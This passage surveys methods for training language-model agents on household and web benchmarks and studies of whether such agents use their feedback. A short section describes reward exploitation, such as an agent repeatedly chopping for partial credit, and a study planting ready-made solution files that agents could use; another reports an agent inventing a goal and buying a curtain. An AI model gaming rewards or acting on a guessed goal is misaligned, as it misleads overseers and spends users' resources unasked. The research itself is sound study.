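Wang, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *E2CL*, collected corrections with less help from an expert. Their method, exploration-based error correction learning, trains small language models in VirtualHome in four steps:

1. The model trains briefly on part of the expert data, enough to plan but not enough to make it merely repeat the expert.
2. In guided exploration, the model follows an expert trajectory and proposes its own action at each step. The environment reports whether that action can run, and the expert's action serves as the correction.
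3. In unguided exploration, the model attempts whole tasks alone. When the environment rejects an action and explains why, GPT-4o suggests a replacement. The researchers keep the replacement only if the environment accepts it.
4. The model trains on all the data, learning to plan, to predict the environment's feedback and to correct a rejected action.

The final training step adds together three losses, each of the same form as the cloning loss:

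L_total = L_plan + L_feedback + L_correct

In one example, an agent that is supposed to go to sleep tries to open a door. The environment returns a message that the agent is not close to the door, and the corrected action is to walk to the bedroom.

Guided exploration never goes more than one step from the expert's path, and it treats any action other than the expert's as an error, even one that would have worked. Unguided exploration goes further, but an action that the environment accepts may still be useless.

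During testing, the agent receives no error messages. Before each action, it predicts the feedback and writes a different action if it expects a rejection. The table compares methods on 50 tasks from the training set and 50 new ones. Similarity is the length of the longest sequence of actions that the plan shares, in order, with a reference plan, divided by the length of the longer of the two plans.

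| Method | Plans that run, seen tasks | Plans that run, new tasks | Similarity to reference, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training | 18% | 16% | 0.16 |
| Behavioural cloning | 70% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 70% | 37% | 0.38 |
| NAT, which trains on good and bad examples | 67% | 49% | 0.44 |
| E2CL | 79% | 57% | 0.46 |

The cloned model's plans ran half as often on new tasks as on familiar ones, so it had learned the expert's routines better than the rules behind them. E2CL's extra training, without the check before each action, raised the share of plans that ran on new tasks from 35% to 47% and their similarity to the reference plans from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the check raised the share that ran to 57%, evidently by preventing rejected actions, but left the similarity unchanged.

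Errors labelled "over occupied", which presumably means reaching for something with full hands, fell by 94% compared with cloning. This sort of local rule appears explicitly in error messages. The study has a serious gap, though, because it doesn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks, and a good plan scores badly if it differs from the reference.

### Learning from a failure and a success

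Error messages can't help with a plan that runs but misses its goal. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, used the outcome of the whole attempt instead. In exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), a cloned model attempts every training task once. The researchers pair each attempt with the expert's attempt at the same task, and discard the pair if both earned the same reward. The model then trains on the pairs with a loss known as direct preference optimisation:

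L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log [π_θ(e⁺|u) / π_ref(e⁺|u)] − β log [π_θ(e⁻|u) / π_ref(e⁻|u)])]

Here e⁺ is the better trajectory, e⁻ is the worse one, and π_ref is a copy of the model frozen before this round of training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better trajectory becomes more likely, or the worse one less likely, relative to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to make the loss small, so the model stays closer to the copy.

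Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the successful trajectory and halves that of the failed one. With β = 0.5, the value Song and colleagues used for ALFWorld, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.69. Then σ gives two thirds and the loss drops to 0.41.

With Llama 2 7B, ETO raised success on ALFWorld's unseen test set from 67.2% to 72.4%. On ScienceWorld's new task variations, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water, the average score rose from 53.0 to 65.0. Adding only the model's own successful attempts to the expert data gave 66.4% on ALFWorld and 54.3 on ScienceWorld, so the model seems to have learned something from its failures that it didn't learn from more successes.

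Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On ALFWorld, the model did worse after the second and third rounds than the cloned model it started from. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories. ETO also needs a model that can already do something useful. On WebShop, a simulated shop, it lowered an untrained model's average score from 17.9 to 12.5. Training that model on its own best attempts raised the score to 48.4, and then applying ETO raised it to 51.2.

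The loss penalizes every step of a failed attempt, even the correct ones. If an agent finds the right mug, heats it and puts it on the wrong table, training makes the whole trajectory less likely, including finding and heating the mug. Those steps would cancel out of the formula if the expert's attempt began with exactly the same text, but one differently worded thought prevents that.

Song and colleagues tried comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories. On WebShop, this version scored 8.3 with the original training settings and 62.8 with gentler ones, compared with 67.4 for whole trajectories. They suspect that the final reward was a poor measure of the quality of a single action. Working out which actions contributed to a result is called the credit assignment problem, a common problem in reinforcement learning.

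### Reinforcement learning with a critic

In reinforcement learning, the model needs no expert attempt to compare with its own. It acts, the environment returns a reward, and training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The surplus is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that policy might choose. The advantage, unlike the loss in the first section, compares an action with the model's own average. Even a weak agent often chooses actions that beat this average.

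Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the advantage while limiting how far each update can go. It maximises

J(θ) = E[min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)], where r = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

The ratio r is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the model collected the data, and ε is now a small limit such as 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +1, J stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12. This limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the policy. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that estimates V.

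In a system called TWOSOME, Tan and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA-7B on the kitchen and household tasks described earlier. They froze the original model and trained about 4.2 million added weights, along with a small critic attached to the model's last layer. All the experiments ran on one GPU. The agent scores only a list of valid actions, so it can't invent an impossible one. It adjusts the scores for the actions' length.

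In the VirtualHome tasks, the agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing and nothing before that. The two salad-making tasks also give 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient, −0.1 for delivering the wrong item and −0.001 for every step.

TWOSOME learned the best behaviour in both salad tasks, using about 10,000 samples in one and 80,000 in the other. A conventional PPO agent, which starts with no knowledge of cooking, learned a worse routine in both and needed more than 500,000 steps to learn it in the harder task. The PPO agent also failed the task that requires freeing a hand before turning on the television, even after the researchers hid all irrelevant actions.

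The language model's general knowledge reduced the number of trials, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the model still takes far more time and computation than training a conventional agent from scratch. TWOSOME has to run the model on every valid action each time it makes a choice.

The agent's training carried over to other tasks. After learning to heat a pancake, it always succeeded with cheese, a hamburger, an apple pie and a pizza. It also completed the television task 97% of the time without having trained on it. The untrained model could barely do that task, and heating one pancake doesn't fill both hands. The training did little harm to the model's general abilities. Its largest drop on four language tests was from 33% to 30%.

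Other studies had much less success with PPO. Wang and colleagues found that it barely improved a cloned model. In Song and colleagues' tests, it cut success on ALFWorld's unseen set from 67.2% to 29.1%. They attribute the drop to unstable training and a reward given only for complete success. That reward can't be the whole explanation, because a newer model trained with PPO in a later study reached 80.4% on the same benchmark. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the starting model and training settings.

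### Comparing attempts with one another

Training a reliable critic is difficult, so group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. The model attempts the same task N times from the same starting state, and each attempt's return is compared with the group's average:

A(τᵢ) = (R(τᵢ) − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here τᵢ is the i-th trajectory, R(τᵢ) is its return, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. Every action in a trajectory receives the same advantage.

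Suppose an agent must put a mug on a desk and makes four attempts:

- In the first, it carries the mug to the desk and puts it down.
- In the second, it reaches the desk with the mug, walks to a shelf, walks back and then puts the mug down.
- In the third and fourth, it never finds the mug.

The returns are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The pointless walk to the shelf gets +1, the same as putting the mug down, and training makes both more likely. Any sensible searching in the failed attempts gets −1.

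Such errors partly average out over many groups. Detours use up steps, so they should appear somewhat more often in failures than in successes. But the signal against any particular detour is weak, and the model may need very many attempts to learn from it.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method for judging individual actions without running extra attempts. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, partly because agents return to earlier states. GiGPO collects all the actions the agent took from each repeated state and compares what followed.

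Each action first receives a discounted return, which is smaller the longer the reward takes to arrive:

Rₜ = Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ, summed from k = t to the end of the attempt

The discount γ is at most 1. The step-level advantage compares this return with those of the other actions taken from the same state, and GiGPO adds it to the advantage of the whole attempt:

A_step(aₜ) = (Rₜ − mean) / std

A(aₜ) = A_attempt + ω · A_step

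Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1. In the mug example, the agent stands at the desk holding the mug three times across the four attempts. With γ = 0.9, the comparison works out as follows:

| Action at the desk, with the mug in hand | Discounted return | Advantage of the attempt | Step-level advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt: put the mug down | 1 | +1 | +0.71 | +1.71 |
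| Second attempt: walk to the shelf | 0.81 | +1 | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| Second attempt, after returning: put the mug down | 1 | +1 | +0.71 | +1.71 |

Walking to the shelf delays the reward by two steps, so the return is 0.9², or 0.81. The detour's total advantage is now negative, so training makes the detour less likely even though the attempt succeeded.

This result depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which magnifies the small difference between 1 and 0.81. Feng and colleagues also tested a version without the division, in which the walk would get +0.37 and putting the mug down +0.56, so the detour would still earn credit, but less. The two versions had almost the same overall success rate on ALFWorld.

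The step-level comparison can also penalise a sensible but unlucky choice. In the earlier bowl example, all the attempts in a group would share one home. If the bowl in that home is in the sink, going to the sink first earns the higher advantage. Training favours going to the cupboard first only when it averages over many homes.

The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures for trained models are averages of three training runs:

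| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no training | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| ReAct prompt, no training | 12.8% | 31.2% |
| PPO, with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% |

All three training methods beat prompting by a wide margin. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly better than GRPO, so dropping the critic did not improve success there. GiGPO beat GRPO by about 13 percentage points, and on tasks with two objects, success rose from 64.7% to 79.2%. Removing either part of the advantage made the smaller model clearly worse. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the comparison with the smaller model and got 75.8% for GRPO, 85.5% for GiGPO and 90.1% for its own variant.

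The extra calculation adds only about half a second to a six-minute training round, but it needs states that repeat. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states came up more than once. Early in training, over a fifth came up at least ten times because the agent looped or tried invalid actions, so much of the data for comparison came from these wasted steps.

GiGPO groups states only when they match exactly, which can happen with text descriptions but almost never with camera images. If no state repeats, GiGPO gives the same result as GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states instead, but they had not yet tested this.

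### Rewarding nothing but completion

*Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher score on ALFWorld with a method that doesn't judge individual steps. Embodied Planner-R1 gives the agent a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. In each update, Qwen2.5-7B makes five attempts at each of 128 tasks, and training uses the same group advantage as GRPO.

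The trained model succeeded in 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks and scored 79.9% on ScienceWorld. In the same set-up, cloning reached 79.9% on ALFWorld and 62.3% on ScienceWorld, and ETO reached 82.1% and 56.2%. ETO scored lower than cloning on ScienceWorld, the reverse of what Song and colleagues had found with an older model.

The two studies gave their models different information, so the 97.8% doesn't show that step-level comparisons are unnecessary. Fei and colleagues' model received the full history of the attempt, while Feng and colleagues' protocol provides only the two most recent steps, according to *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026). The task is much harder for an agent without a record of which drawers it has opened, however good its training.

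Training also shortened the agent's attempts on ScienceWorld from about 20 actions to 12.5, and invalid actions almost disappeared within 50 updates. Two features of the setup favour short solutions, even though the reward does not penalise wasted steps. An agent that wastes steps reaches the 30-step limit more often, and the training formula averages over the steps of each attempt, so each step of a 10-step success counts three times as much as each step of a 30-step success.

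### Using a simulator as the expert

*RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) combined cloning, DAgger and reinforcement learning to train an agent that works from camera images. A single 3-billion-parameter model acts as a scheduler and provides five abilities the scheduler can call: suggesting where to search, locating an object in the image, describing the object's state, turning a command into actions, and summarising what the last actions achieved.

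The model first trains on 640,000 examples made from expert plans. It then attempts the training tasks itself, and the simulator's hidden records of where everything is provide the correct answers for the situations it reaches. This solves DAgger's main practical problem, because a program can provide hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for a human expert to provide. Finally, reinforcement learning improves the scheduler's choices.

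That last stage handles credit assignment by asking how much each choice would cost an expert who took over afterwards. Let A*(s, a) be the expert's advantage. It is zero for the best choice and negative for every other, which makes it the loss from the first section with the sign reversed, except that this expert knows things the agent can't see. The model generates G choices for the same situation, and each one receives

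Â(s, aᵢ) = A*(s, aᵢ) − (1/G) Σⱼ A*(s, aⱼ)

If three choices have expert advantages of 0, −0.1 and −0.5, subtracting their mean of −0.2 gives scores of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. Training therefore encourages the middle choice even though it isn't the best, so a weak model can improve gradually. Each choice can be scored before the attempt ends.

Xu and colleagues tested the stages separately on the visual version of ALFWorld and on EB-ALFRED, the household part of EmbodiedBench:

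| Training | ALFWorld with images | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Expert plans only | 44.8% | 62.0% |
| Expert plans, then reworded expert plans | 41.8% | 64.7% |
| Expert plans, then the model's own attempts with corrections | 73.1% | 64.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 67.0% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most direct evidence that copying an expert leaves an agent unprepared. On ALFWorld, a second batch of expert data did not improve the first-stage result, while the model's own corrected attempts raised it by 28 percentage points. On EB-ALFRED, the two kinds of data worked equally well. Xu and colleagues point out that ALFWorld requires longer searches, which give an agent more chances to leave the expert's path.

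### When most attempts fail

Group methods get no training signal from a group in which every attempt has the same return, because every advantage is then zero. In Feng and colleagues' study, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 4.1% of tasks and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.8%. If all tasks were equally hard for a given model, all eight attempts would fail in 72% of the smaller model's groups and 28% of the larger model's. A robot that never succeeds at inserting a plug would produce no useful groups.

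Training the model to imitate an expert first raises its starting success rate, and partial rewards, such as the 0.2 that Tan and colleagues give for chopping, let the agent learn before its first success. RoboAgent's expert can score a choice even if the attempt would have failed, but someone has to program that expert.

The other obstacle is the number of attempts. The training in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* has 250 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 32,000 attempts of up to 50 actions. A text game can run attempts in parallel, but the elevator robot takes six minutes for each one, so it would need 133 days of continuous running.

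Several groups have tried to train agents without playing out every attempt in the environment. RoboAgent's scheduler reads only text, so Xu and colleagues ran one stage of its training without the simulator, using 25,000 synthetic histories, some with deliberate errors in the feedback. *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns a long planning task into single-turn training problems. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing planners lack a deterministic check that requires little computation and shows whether a plan is valid in its target world. It proposes a symbolic form of reinforcement learning.

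### Learning the simulator instead of the task

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Partial credit makes this more likely. If an agent could collect 0.2 every time it chopped a tomato, six chops would earn more than serving the salad. Fei and colleagues argue that a reward for completion alone leaves less to exploit, although they did not test this against other rewards. Even that reward gives the agent no incentive to do anything the simulator doesn't check, so a robot that slams a mug onto the desk earns the same 1 as one that sets it down gently.

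An agent can also come to depend on help that exists only in training. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a list of admissible actions in its ALFWorld prompt at every step. An agent trained with this list can reach a high score without learning that a closed cupboard must be opened before anything can be taken out, because the list leaves out actions that wouldn't work. A robot in a physical kitchen would have no such list. E2CL's agents had to learn such rules from having their actions rejected, which is harder but closer to what a robot would face.

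Training transfers less well when the test tasks differ more from the training tasks. Embodied Planner-R1 succeeded in 99.3% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar environments and 96.3% in unseen ones, where the types of task stay the same. On ScienceWorld, where the substances and goals can also change, its score fell from 83.7% in familiar settings to 76.2% in unseen ones.

The drop is much larger in a different simulator. RoboAgent's success rate fell from 67.0% on EB-ALFRED to 22.3% on EB-Habitat, which has different objects, actions and task types. Xu and colleagues report a similar fall, from 55.3% to 22.0%, for *RoboGPT-R1* (2025), another small planner trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, which had no special training for either benchmark, scored below RoboAgent on EB-ALFRED, at 56.3%, but reached 59.0% on EB-Habitat.

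## Do trained agents use the feedback they receive?

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests whether agents must respond to what they find in order to succeed in ALFWorld, the source of many of the scores in the previous section. An agent that completes nine out of ten household tasks appears to do this, since cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet seems to require noticing the bowl and keeping track of what has been done with it. The paper's set of tests, LOOKOUT, alters what an agent receives and measures whether its actions change.

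### A script that barely looks

Chen and Chen first wrote Patrol, a script with no language model. It counts how often each kind of object appears in each kind of place in the training games, then searches the most likely places first. At each place, it opens anything that is closed and checks only whether the target object is there. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed routine for that type of task, such as take, clean and place.

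When asked to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol looks in cabinets 6 and 5, finds a bowl in cabinet 4 and finishes in ten steps. It solved all 134 games in the unseen test set, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 games in familiar rooms. ALFWorld's hand-written expert, which can read hidden facts about the game, solved only 90.3% of the unseen games.

A high score on ALFWorld therefore requires an agent to recognise the target and follow a sensible search order, but not much more. Patrol has the advantage of handwritten routines, which a model must learn for itself. It also benefits from ALFWorld's layouts, because objects turn up in much the same places from one home to the next. In one of its two failures, the ladle was on a dining table that came after 27 cabinets in the search order.

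### How the action list gives away the target

The agents that Chen and Chen tested also receive the admissible-action list at every step. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the agent can see a bowl in cabinet 4. A second version of Patrol read this list, ignored the descriptions of the room and still solved every unseen game.

The agent can thus learn whether the target is present from either the observations or the list, and an ordinary success rate doesn't show which it used. To test this, Chen and Chen added decoys so that the list offered the target at every stop, whether or not it was there. The list-reading script's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the script that read the observations still solved every game.

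The list also supplies the exact wording of commands, so deleting it altogether is not a fair test. Without it, every language-model agent failed every game. The strongest one wrote "coffee table 1" where the game expects "coffeetable 1". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a cleaner alternative. Its ALFWorld prompt gives only general templates, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", which show the form of a command without revealing where anything is.

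### Altering whole games

LOOKOUT covers six open models. Two are the ordinary 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the other four are agents that researchers trained from them with PPO, GRPO or GiGPO. Each receives the task, its last two steps, the current observation and the action list. The strongest is the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with GiGPO, the method that compares actions taken from the same state. The table shows its results on the unseen games:

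| Test | What changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | Nothing | 91.8% |
| Emptied observations | Every observation is blank, but the list is accurate | 74.6% |
| Decoy actions | The list offers the target at every stop | 83.6% |
| Both of these | Observations are blank and the list has decoys | 23.9% |
| Silent failures | Each attempt to handle an object has a 30% chance of doing nothing | 87.3% |
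| False hint | The task names a place that doesn't hold the target | 64.9% |

The agent won three quarters of its games with every observation blank, so it can hardly have depended on reading its surroundings. It still used observations when it had them. With decoys it did only 8 points worse, so it usually wasn't fooled when the observation contradicted the list. Its performance dropped sharply only when it lost both the observations and the list.

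The false hint is harder to interpret. The agent went straight to the named place in every game, which is sensible because people who say where a bowl is are usually right. A true hint raised success to 99.3%. Checking one wrong place should use only a step or two out of 50, yet the false hint lowered success by 27 percentage points. Chen and Chen conclude that the hint overrides the search order the agent has learned. The short history may also contribute, because the hint stays in the prompt while the record of having checked that place disappears after two steps.

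### Measuring the response to one change

A whole game is a blunt measure, since an agent can ignore a message and still recover later. Chen and Chen therefore took 1,376 moments from games the expert had solved and made edits that changed the correct next action. They added the target where the expert had moved on, removed it where the expert had picked it up, showed a closed cupboard as open and empty, or replaced a report of success with "Nothing happens". They then calculated the agent's responsiveness:

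R = σ · [π(A | x′) − π(A | x)]

Here x is the original input, x′ is the edited one, and A is the action that the edit should make more or less likely. As before, π is the agent's probability of choosing A. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if less likely. If removing a bowl from the description cuts the probability of "take bowl" from 0.9 to 0.4, the responsiveness is 0.5. Responsiveness is 0 if the agent ignores the edit and 1 if it follows the edit completely.

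Averaged over the four kinds of edit, the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent scored 0.50 when only the observation changed, 0.25 when only the list changed and 0.69 when both did. The 1.5-billion-parameter GiGPO agent showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.24 when only the observation changed and 0.44 when only the list did. The same training method can evidently produce agents that rely on different parts of their input, a difference that can't be inferred from their success rates.

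### Carrying on after a reported failure

The agents responded least to feedback on their own actions. For example, after an agent takes a bowl, the edit replaces the confirmation with "Nothing happens" and adjusts the list to match, so the agent should try to take the bowl again. Five of the six models scored below 0.1 for responsiveness, including the larger GiGPO agent at 0.03. The sixth, a small agent trained with GRPO, scored 0.30.

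The same thing happened in full games. Calling the failures in that test "silent" is slightly misleading, because the environment returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason. The larger GiGPO agent had 403 such failures and repeated the failed action after 13 of them.

The agent still won 87.3% of those games because the action list kept it from continuing after a mistake. If an agent wrongly believes it has a bowl, it walks to the sink, finds no command for cleaning a bowl in the list, and has to go back. These detours added an average of 7.4 steps per game. Without such a list, a robot could make washing motions while the bowl is still in the cupboard.

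Patrol shows how small the missing piece is. Without any check on its actions, it won 33.6% of the games with silent failures. That is about what one would expect, since a cleaning task needs the taking, cleaning and placing all to work, and the chance of that is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34.

When Chen and Chen added a rule to the script to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens", it won all 134 games. At a 70% success rate, an action takes about 1.43 tries on average, so three actions should need about 1.3 extra steps. The measured number was 1.7, less than a quarter of the extra steps the language-model agent took because it noticed failed actions late.

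The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained agent because it had little reason to learn this rule. Normal ALFWorld is deterministic, so repeating a failed action is a mistake. A well-trained agent also rarely receives the message. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a GiGPO agent met the preconditions for nearly all its actions.

Training on final results may add to the problem, because a successful attempt earns its reward whether or not the agent read its feedback. Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internalizing Agency from Reflective Experience* that such training leaves much of the feedback unused and mainly makes agents better at repeating a narrow set of behaviours that already work. Judging individual steps, as GiGPO does, doesn't obviously help. The small GiGPO agent responded less to reported failures than the small GRPO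 agent, although one agent per method is too few to compare the methods.

LOOKOUT is also limited to a single benchmark and to models with at most 7 billion parameters, and each agent played each game once. Agents that learned by copying an expert, or without an action list, might behave differently.

### The opposite mistake

Other small models also repeat failed actions often. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, three models built for embodied tasks had repeat rates of 52% to 84% after failed requests in ALFWorld, and recovered in at most 7% of the tasks where something went wrong. Most agent software copies the failed command into the prompt word for word, directly before the message that it didn't work. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this design choice, which may encourage small models to repeat the command.

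An agent may move on after a chance failure or repeat a request that cannot succeed. We would expect both of these seemingly opposite faults if the error message has little influence on the next action and the agent continues with whatever its training or prompt makes most likely.

### Ignoring a ready-made answer

Evidence from software tasks suggests that the problem extends beyond household games and error messages. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In the third, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, the help text described a command that returns the solution.

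On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was much wider on AppWorld, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents avoided such a file because using it looked like cheating or because they suspected a trap. They had another model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution. It found no case of an agent rejecting the solution as suspicious, and in most cases the agent never mentioned it. The agents were able to understand the solution, since they used it and solved far more tasks when the researchers put it directly in the prompt.

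More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the Terminal-Bench solution, which it did in 37% of runs at its highest reasoning setting and 11% at its lowest. Giving agents a special file-editing tool made them less likely to use what they had found, perhaps because they went straight to a familiar editing routine.

An unexpected file differs somewhat from the result of an agent's own action, because the file is an unrequested extra, whereas a failed grasp changes what the agent has to do next. The models are also a generation behind the best current ones. Still, the study shows that an agent's prompt can contain easily understood text that has no visible effect on its plan.

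### Reasoning that stops depending on the situation

An agent can write out its reasoning without considering what it has observed. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) show in *RAGEN-2* how reinforcement learning can turn this reasoning into boilerplate. They trained small models, mostly with 3 billion parameters, on puzzles and other tasks, including Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets.

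Researchers often monitor such training through entropy, a measure of how varied the model's text is. The trouble is that text can vary without depending on the situation. If X is everything the model has been shown and Z is its reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The first part, I(X; Z), is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the situation that produced it. The second, H(Z | X), measures how much the reasoning varies when the model faces the same situation repeatedly. An agent that writes "I should move carefully towards the goal" in a hundred different ways, whatever the puzzle, produces varied reasoning with almost no mutual information. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

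They estimate the mutual information by matching each piece of reasoning to the situation it was written in. They calculate how likely the model would be to write that reasoning in each situation in a batch, then check whether the true situation gives the highest probability. With 64 situations, reasoning that was the same in every situation would be matched correctly 1.56% of the time. During training, this score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across training runs, the best version of the measure had a moderate correlation with success (0.39), while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

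The explanation is that when all attempts at a task earn about the same reward, the reward provides only a weak training signal. The training formula also contains terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its wording varied, and these act equally on every task. When the reward signal is weak, these terms outweigh it and gradually erase the differences in how the model responds to different situations.

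Wang and colleagues propose training only on tasks where the rewards differ enough. With PPO, this raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, although in a few other set-ups it made no difference or slightly reduced success. Their measure applies to the agent's reasoning, not its actions. An agent can write a stock phrase and still choose the right move, so the study supports LOOKOUT's findings but does not explain them.

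### Acting without a task

An agent can also keep track of its surroundings but lose track of its task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted attempts partway through and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could then take an action or ask a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 81% of its ALFWorld responses, and Qwen3-8B did so in 98.5%.

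GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when recent events suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Opening a safe does little harm, but some guesses would matter to a user. In a simulated shop, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it had no stated goal, concluded that it must want grey because it had just selected grey, and bought the curtain.

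Training seems to strengthen this habit. As Liu and colleagues trained seven models on successful attempts, the models' attention (a measure of how much each word feeds into the next) moved away from the task and towards the current observation. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a choice, so they also replaced the original tasks with ones that made the recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models chose the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

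A possible reason is that the next step in a demonstration is often predictable from the last few, so a model can imitate it without using the task. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applies when swapping the task changes the model's predictions less than it did before training. For Qwen3-8B, average success on new kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

According to Chen and Chen, a second 2026 study by Liu and colleagues found that agents also ignore changes to the order of their history. The history can still be useful, because a list of searched cupboards is just as helpful in any order. In *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026), an agent completed 13.6% of BabyAI tasks without a history, 54.4% with its last four interactions and 60.0% with its last eight.

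Agents may copy the procedure in their history more readily than they use its facts. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents outdated records of an earlier task. When a hand-written record included a step that read back the stored result, agents did the same after 84% of their first changes and succeeded 88% of the time. When agents had done the earlier task themselves, they read the result back only 30% of the time and succeeded 46% of the time.

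### Stronger models do respond

The best current models seem much less prone to ignoring feedback. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the blindness test to 870 household tasks. The same software carries out every model's commands and returns images, but never states whether a command worked. The instructions also omit details, such as which dishes are dirty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 42.1% of tasks with normal images and 6.1% with black ones.

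Without images, the agent still carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution, compared with 70.5% when it had them. It could follow the predictable part of a task from the instruction alone, but it rarely finished the task. The difference from the ALFWorld agent's 74.6% is probably due as much to the benchmark as to the model, since SCOPER, unlike ALFWorld, has no action list that reveals what the images show.

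Wei and colleagues also made some actions fail on purpose, for example by letting an object slip from the gripper. GPT-6 Astra completed 70.8% of the tasks in which this happened, while models with 4 to 9 billion parameters completed between 10% and 26%. Telling GPT-6 Astra whether its last action had worked raised its overall success rate by 6.8 points, so it doesn't detect every failure on its own.

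A video-game benchmark shows a similar gap between models. In *GTAGym* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was making progress again within ten decisions after 65.7% of its first errors, compared with 22% to 26% for the models from outside OpenAI.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that changes only the agent's memory of what went wrong. The paper's 40 robot-arm tasks are built around hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns anticlockwise, so repeating the obvious approach never works. GPT-6 Astra solved half the tasks on the first attempt, and in 87% of those successes it made an error and corrected it during the attempt.

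When an agent failed its first attempt, the researchers reset the scene and either let it continue with its full history or started a new agent without that history. Within three attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86% of cases with the history and 62% without it. Both groups share the same first attempts, so the 24-point difference comes from what the agent learned by failing.

These models still notice failures more easily than they explain them. When Xie and colleagues told fresh agents only that an earlier attempt on the harder traps had failed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 29% of the time. When the agents were told the hidden cause, its success rate rose to 71%. Before learning the cause, the agents tended to blame a clumsy movement and adjust their speed or force.

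GPT-6 Astra also needed twice as many decisions on RoboColiseum without its summary of movement errors, another sign that it uses such information. But none of these studies applied LOOKOUT's edits to a model this strong, so how it would respond to a single changed message is unknown.

### Can't read it, or never needed to?

The trained ALFWorld agents may fail to process the message "Nothing happens", or they may never have encountered a situation where they should retry after seeing it. To test which explanation is right, Chen and Chen propose giving two copies of the GiGPO agent the same amount of extra training, one in games with silent failures and the other in normal games. If only the first learned to retry, lack of exposure would explain the original result.

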